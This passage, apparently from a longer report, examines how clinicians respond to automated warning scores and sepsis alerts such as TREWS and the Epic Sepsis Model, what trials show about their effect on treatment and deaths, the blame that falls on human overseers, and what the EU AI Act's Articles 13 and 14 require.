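Some hospitals require staff to respond to every alert. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane, Australia. Software there calculates a score from a patient's vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure. A high enough score triggers an alert, and the nurse must then examine the patient and, in more serious cases, call a doctor. The larger hospital had about 150,000 of these alerts in 2019, or around 410 a day.

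One junior doctor described a patient whose blood pressure was normally 95 and caused no symptoms. When it dropped to 89, just below the threshold of 90, the nurse had to call the doctor in the middle of the night. Such calls take time that staff could spend on other patients. But three doctors warned against loosening the criteria just because the alerts were repetitive, since these patients were still at risk.

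Experienced nurses worried more about what happened when no alert appeared. Several had seen colleagues correctly suspect that a patient was getting worse but fail to act, apparently because the score was still below the threshold. Fifteen interviews can't show how often this happens. Readers of partly highlighted text may make a similar mistake if they assume that unmarked statements are safe.

Clinicians found the warning scores most useful for deciding which patients to see first, and junior staff found it easier to call a senior colleague when they could point to a score. Clinicians also found a score useful for checking their own ideas after examining the patient. If the software suggested a diagnosis first, they might look only for evidence of that diagnosis. A nurse educator had seen people become convinced that a patient had sepsis when the cause was something unrelated.

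### A sepsis alert that staff kept answering

Staff responded to most alerts from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which was developed at Johns Hopkins University in the US to identify patients who may have sepsis. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals over two years, and staff recorded a judgement on 89% of the alerts, including 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the cases they judged. The 89% includes alerts where staff judged that the patient did not have sepsis, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give an override rate.

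By contrast, staff at another US health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. As described earlier, this model has a high rate of false alarms.

Accuracy is one likely reason for the difference. TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases, and its developers designed it to allow for other illnesses that look like sepsis. After feedback from clinicians, they also changed it to raise an alert only after a sign of organ damage. This probably prevented some false alarms but delayed warnings for some patients.

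An alert must also add to what people already suspect. The Epic model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but this fell to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from signs that doctors were already worried.

The developers of TREWS also worked with nurses and doctors from the start to fit it into their routines. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this a major reason for its success, but acknowledges that the two systems also differed in their data, their definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them. Nobody randomly assigned hospitals to one system or the other, so the comparison can't show how much each difference mattered.

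Records of how staff used TREWS suggest that both familiarity and workload affect responses. When a patient had sepsis, staff were about 22% more likely to respond within three hours if they had recently answered another alert. Emergency department staff were also about 22% more likely than other staff to respond in that time. But staff were less likely to respond promptly when there had been many alerts in the previous day. They were also more likely to dismiss a correct alert in the evening or at night, perhaps because they were busier.

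Staff were also more likely to dismiss correct alerts for patients without the typical symptoms. Of the patients with sepsis whose alerts staff answered, 29% never had the alert confirmed. Warnings may help most for patients without those symptoms, since a doctor would probably recognise a typical case without help. A system can therefore have a high response rate even though staff dismiss correct alerts in the cases where they most need it.

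### Faster treatment and better outcomes

An alert can change what doctors do without helping their patients. When staff confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order about 1.85 hours sooner after the alert than when staff dismissed it or didn't answer. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, among 6,877 patients, confirmation within three hours was also associated with a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), after adjustment for other differences between patients.

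These figures compare patients whose TREWS alerts staff confirmed quickly with other patients who had alerts, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Staff more often dismissed alerts for very ill patients and for those with unusual symptoms. Such patients might have been more likely to die whatever the staff did, and the adjustment could account only for recorded differences. Wards that respond promptly may also be well run and give better care in other ways.

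Randomised trials avoid most of this problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two that compared patients with sepsis who had an alert with similar patients who didn't:

| Alert | Patients | Measure | Without alert | With alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag in the patient's record and automatic message to a pharmacist | 598 | Median time to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
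| Machine-learning alert in a Thai hospital | 574 | Share given antibiotics within an hour | 60.1% | 68.4% |

In the first trial, patients with the alert also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days for the others. This suggests that the faster treatment helped. But the alert came with a message to a pharmacist, who could prepare the drug or remind the doctor, so the trial can't show what the alert would have done alone. In the Thai trial, the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, because most patients were already getting treatment quickly.

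Other alerts have had no effect even on treatment. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* describes a trial by Scott and colleagues of a warning for septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis. In this stepped-wedge trial, the researchers switched the warning on at different sites in a random order. The share of patients who received early treatment was 39.0% in one condition and 38.9% in the other, and the warning had no material effect on how many went into shock.

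A larger stepped-wedge trial, on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, did find a benefit. Its software used no machine learning and raised an alert when a patient met at least two of three simple criteria. Before each ward's start date, the software recorded alerts without showing them to staff. Once staff could see the alerts, they ordered more intravenous fluids and more tests of lactate, a substance in the blood that can indicate poor circulation. Fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days, as HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports.

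According to NEJM Clinician, ward staff received training as well as on-screen alerts, and the hospital expected nurses and doctors to acknowledge each alert and record what they did. A simple rule may do more good than a sophisticated prediction if staff act on the rule and ignore the prediction, but the trial didn't compare the two.

The same difficulty affects an evaluation by Gallo and colleagues, also described in the scoping review of causal studies. When a patient's predicted risk of deterioration crossed a threshold, an alert prompted a nurse and a doctor to meet about the case. The researchers compared patients just above the threshold with those just below it, who should have been almost equally ill. Together, the alert and meeting reduced by 10.4 percentage points the share of patients whose care had to be escalated. That estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and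 the meeting may have mattered more than the prediction that prompted it.

Trials and other studies of automated sepsis alerts are fairly encouraging overall. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* found that alerts reduced deaths, with a smaller benefit in intensive care than in emergency departments and on general wards. The paper suggests that alerts add less in intensive care because staff there already monitor patients closely. The trials show that warnings can improve care when staff know what to do next. Flagging dangerous treatments may not have the same effect, because a risk flag marks an option to avoid rather than a patient who needs attention.

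Kentucky judges made different bail decisions when they saw recommendations alongside risk predictions, but that doesn't show whether fewer of the defendants they released missed a court date or were arrested again.

### Responsibility and blame

Participants in an online experiment may lose a small bonus for a mistake. At work, a mistake can lead to a complaint, a lawsuit or the loss of a job. A flag can increase that risk by creating a record that the system warned the person.

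Suppose a doctor is choosing between options B and C and accepts the system's estimates. B is worth 11 points more on average but has an uncertainty flag. B fails 15% of the time, and when it does, colleagues will ask why she ignored the flag, whereas nobody will question a failure with C. Once the blame for a failure with B feels worse to her than losing about 73 points, C becomes the better choice for her (0.15 × 73 ≈ 11). She may then choose C, which is worse for the patient, even if she understands the flag perfectly.

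Decision-makers can also face blame whether they follow a system or override it. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the example of social workers who use predictive software in child welfare. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, but also blame them if they follow it and it treats families unfairly. Htin calls a person in this position a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for a system somebody else designed.

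Htin's best-known case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was watching a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin argues that people can't stay alert for long while watching a system that nearly always works. His article is a legal argument and doesn't measure how fear of blame affects decisions, but it gives a reason to doubt that people will use a flag at work as they did in an experiment.

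Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. An uncertainty flag would have this effect if a doctor had to sign off every flagged treatment but had no time to order a test. The hospital could then show that a person had reviewed the decision, although the review could hardly have changed it.

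### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of this information for high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and policing. Article 13 requires providers to give the organisations that use a system instructions covering its accuracy, its limitations and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Article 14 requires a design that lets human overseers understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others. Neither article specifically requires a flag on each doubtful prediction, so a provider might comply by stating the system's average accuracy in a manual, without showing on the screen that a suggested option has only four similar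 past cases.

A duty to inform people doesn't mean the information improves their choices. The doctors who overrode 93% of their drug alerts had received every warning. Gaube and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. To meet it, a hospital would have to check that the flags appeared and also measure what happened to patients after staff saw them.
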